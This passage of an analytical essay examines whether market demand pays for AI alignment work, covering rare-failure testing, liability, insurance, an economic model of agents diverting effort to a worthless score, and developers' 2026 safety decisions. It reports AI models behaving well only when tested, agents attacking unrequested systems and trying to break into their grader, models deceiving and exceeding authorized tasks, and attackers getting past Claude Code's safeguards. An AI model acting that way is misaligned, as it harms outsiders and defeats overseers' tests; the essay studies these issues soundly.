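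A company can usually tell within a few weeks whether a model follows instructions, but rare failures take much longer to measure. Suppose one model does something seriously wrong in one in 10,000 tasks, and another in one in 100,000. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, the first has a 90% chance of no failures and the second a 99% chance. The trial will probably show no difference, so the company has no reason to pay more for the model that is ten times safer. To be 95% confident that a model's failure rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure, and someone would have to check them all.

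Customers can learn about a model's failures faster together than alone. Kahn reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in late 2025. If each ran 1,000 tasks a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce 30,000 failures a day, and the developer's reputation would soon suffer. Customers can therefore collectively punish failures that are rare for any one of them, provided that they notice the failures and trace them to the model. Askell and colleagues warn that learning this way leaves customers and the public exposed until the failures occur, which doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible.

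Reputation doesn't help customers identify a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test or a reviewer but may misbehave otherwise. Its record would look the same as an honest model's, however many tasks customers checked. A developer that had spent heavily to remove such behaviour couldn't prove to customers that it had succeeded, and a rival that had spent nothing could make the same claim at a lower price. The comparison with crash tests fails here because a car performs the same way in the laboratory as on the road.

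The developer may not know how safe its system is either. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that is overconfident about its system will invest too little in safety, even if its customers would pay for more. Better tests would therefore help developers find what to fix and give customers a result they could pay for.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Askell and colleagues use a 2018 recall of Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault to show why customers' demand isn't enough to ensure safety. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the car, but only the buyer decides how much to spend on brakes. With AI, the buyer can bear an even smaller share of the harm. For example, a court that buys software to assess defendants suffers little when the software treats them unfairly.

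Some customers want to do harm. According to Choi, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had got around Claude Code's safeguards and used it to automate major stages of an espionage campaign. These attackers would have preferred a less safe product. Daniela Amodei's remark is true of most businesses, but much of the work on preventing misuse protects other people from customers.

Liability law can make developers pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the developers own. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. If it cared only about profit, it would spend at most $100 million a year to remove the risk, which is 1% of the expected harm. Stricter liability wouldn't change this, because the limit is the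 developer's ability to pay.

Insurance could help with smaller losses. An insurer that covers harm from AI has a reason to inspect systems and charge less for the safer ones, and it can compare results across thousands of customers. But since January 2026, standard policy wording from Verisk has let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion may make a company more careful, since it has to pay for the damage itself, but it also removes the insurer, who is best placed to tell the company which system is safer.

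Competition between developers can weaken the incentive further. If one company cuts safety work to release sooner, its rivals have a reason to do the same, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Drug companies also gain from being early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't usually compete this way because regulation, liability and customers have together set a minimum level of safety below which a company can't profitably go. All three were much weaker for AI when the paper was written.

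Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies a different way in which markets might help. In this economic model, each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent that values the firm's profit but also values a score that is worthless to the owner, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent diverts capacity, b, towards the score until

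m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

where ψ and b₀ describe how much the agent values the score, and m is the share of profit that firms can expect to keep after allowing for a disaster that hits all of them.

Market prices limit diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms need fewer employees and wages fall, which makes the next unit of useful work more profitable. But the chance of a disaster grows with the total capacity diverted, and a disaster reduces profits without reducing the score, so this risk encourages more diversion. As an invented example, suppose ψ is 10, b₀ is 1 and the profit from one more unit of useful work is 2. With no risk of disaster, the agent diverts 4 units. With a 20% chance of losing half of all output, m falls to 0.9 and the agent diverts about 4.6 units, if wages stay the same.

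Each firm in Pinter's model treats the risk of disaster as beyond its control, so it ignores the risk its own agent creates for the others. Firms can pay for checks that discourage diversion, but if they all simply check more, wages rise and part of the benefit disappears. People can be better off if firms together shift a little spending from AI capacity to checking. This suggests that customers acting separately may buy too little checking, even when it works. How much this matters in practice is unknown. Pinter asked frontier models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied little diversion, but such estimates are poor evidence about real agents.

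### Consistent behaviour and good intentions

A system can be predictable without being aligned. Vivint's fixed rule for sending surveys, for example, required no progress in alignment. A developer can sell a lot of predictability by surrounding a model with ordinary software of this kind.

The tests that buyers are likely to use don't measure intentions either. Rabanser and colleagues state that their reliability metrics leave out value alignment and deliberate attacks, and that by "safety" they mean only limits on how much harm an agent's failures do. They calculate the safety score as

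1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations)

where the severity of a violation is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues are well aware of this problem. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters, and they recommend treating it as a separate requirement.

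Even this score doesn't show why an agent broke a rule. One agent may have misread an instruction, while another understood it but ignored it to get a better result. A customer who sees one violation from each may treat them alike, but the second agent is more worrying if someone later gives it more power.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. The agents pursued success at the task very persistently, so a buyer who measured only consistency might have rated them highly.

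A good reply to this objection is that predictability in the full sense includes foreseeing what a system will do in untried situations, and knowing what the system is trying to achieve helps a great deal with that. A bank that asked for this kind of predictability would be asking for something very close to alignment. But at present buyers mostly ask for things they can put in a contract, such as identical outputs, complete records or a maximum error rate.

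### Which alignment work buyers fund

Nobody has measured how much customers pay for each kind of alignment work. A reasonable guess depends on whether customers suffer when the work is neglected and whether they can tell it has been done.

| Alignment work | Do buyers fund it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Yes | A failure spoils the customer's own task, and the customer notices |
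| Calibration, so that stated confidence matches accuracy | Yes | The customer can check fewer outputs |
| Staying within authorized tasks | Yes | Violations can destroy the customer's data or spend its money |
| Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside | Partly | Customers want reasons for particular decisions, which need less research |
| Outside audits | Partly | Each customer benefits from audits that others pay for |
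| Finding hidden goals | Hardly | Customers can't tell whether the developer has succeeded |
| Preventing catastrophes | Hardly | Most of the harm would fall on other people |

The value of calibration is the easiest to calculate. In the medical audits described earlier, a hospital needed 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 cases with one model than with another that was almost equally accurate. If a clinician's review costs $20, the hospital saves $1,920 per 1,000 cases, and the developer can charge the hospital part of that saving.

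Buyers' demand is a less reliable incentive for training agents to stay within authorized tasks. Customers will pay to stop an agent from deleting their database, but much less to stop it from using their account to attack someone else's. They may also be satisfied once the violations they can see have stopped. If a developer trains a model only against those violations, it may learn to stay within its task or to leave it only where customers don't look, and either version would sell equally well for a while.

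Buyers' demand might or might not encourage the interpretability research that alignment needs. A lender can use a fairly simple tool to explain why it refused a loan, but finding a model's hidden goal requires methods that work even if the model's stated reasons are false. Kahn reports that businesses also care about why models produce particular outputs, so they might fund some of the basic research. But a developer guided by customer demand would stop improving its explanations once they were good enough for a compliance department.

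Audits have a simpler problem. Suppose an audit costs $5 million and is worth $20,000 to each of 1,000 customers. No single customer would pay for it, even though it is worth $20 million in total. The developer can solve this by commissioning the audit and raising its prices slightly, but then it chooses and pays its own auditor, and customers have to judge whether the auditor was strict. Customers are also likely to want an audit of the failures that could hurt them. Blattner and colleagues showed, for lenders and regulators, that an audit is most useful where the two sides' interests differ. Customers and the public both have interests that differ from the developer's, but on different points.

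In the cases in the last two rows of the table, developers may still do such work, but the money has to come from somewhere other than customers who want that work done, such as profits on other products, investors who accept lower returns, governments or donors.

### What developers did in 2026

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that month that the model had shown more deception in tests and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

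Customer demand could explain at least half of this decision. Customers would quickly complain about a coding agent that exceeds its task, and OpenAI might have held the model back for that reason alone. Deception is harder for customers to notice, so it gives OpenAI less commercial reason to hold a model back. Outsiders don't know how bad each result was, so they can't tell which one led to the decision. The delay was also short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

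Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before resuming that work. The company also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026), while OpenAI introduced monitoring that pauses a model if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. The companies made these changes mainly because of a series of incidents during their own tests, some of which harmed outsiders. Customers pay for reliability and privacy, so they may have accepted the wait for new features.

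Customer demand is much less likely to explain Anthropic's next step. In November it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's parameters, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

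Customers in 2027 will hardly be able to tell whether those six weeks made the model safer, and most would rather have had it sooner. Daniela Amodei described that pressure in an interview at Stanford published by McDowell (2026). Until recently, she said, safety and commercial interests had been entirely aligned, because businesses dislike unpredictable products. The new tension was over when to release a model. Anthropic had held back its powerful Mythos-class model because of the risk of cyberattacks, but customers who agreed with the aim still wanted access, so in this case buyers' demand gave Anthropic a commercial reason to be less cautious.

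Conviction is a better explanation for the training delay, though there are others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He expects one company's caution to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect. By this account, competition for employees does more to spread caution than competition for buyers. The essay also proposes laws that would make rivals take similar steps, which would reduce what Anthropic loses by going first.

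The delay was also small compared with what some critics want. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The group's forecasters estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company may accept a six-week delay out of conviction but be unable to survive one of several years.

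Both developers also agreed to give outside evaluators access. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, and called on governments to make its rivals do the same. He would have had less need to ask for a rule if he had expected customers to reward the practice strongly. By October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had such access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations.

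OpenAI's decision followed Anthropic's within about two months, which fits the idea of a race to the top. But between the two announcements, on September 29, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that, as Amodei notes, encouraged similar steps. We therefore can't tell from the timing whether OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, the government or its own concerns.

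The government's role is clearer in the hiring of auditors. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, but customer demand is unlikely to have led six companies to agree on the same date.

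The assessors and auditors could still strengthen customers' demand, because they can examine things that customers can't. If a bank could compare reports on two developers, it could choose the one with fewer problems, and developers would then earn something from work that customers couldn't see before. That depends on what the reports are allowed to contain. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. The assessors would also need to use the same tests, since a bank can't compare two developers if one report covers hidden goals and the other covers office security.
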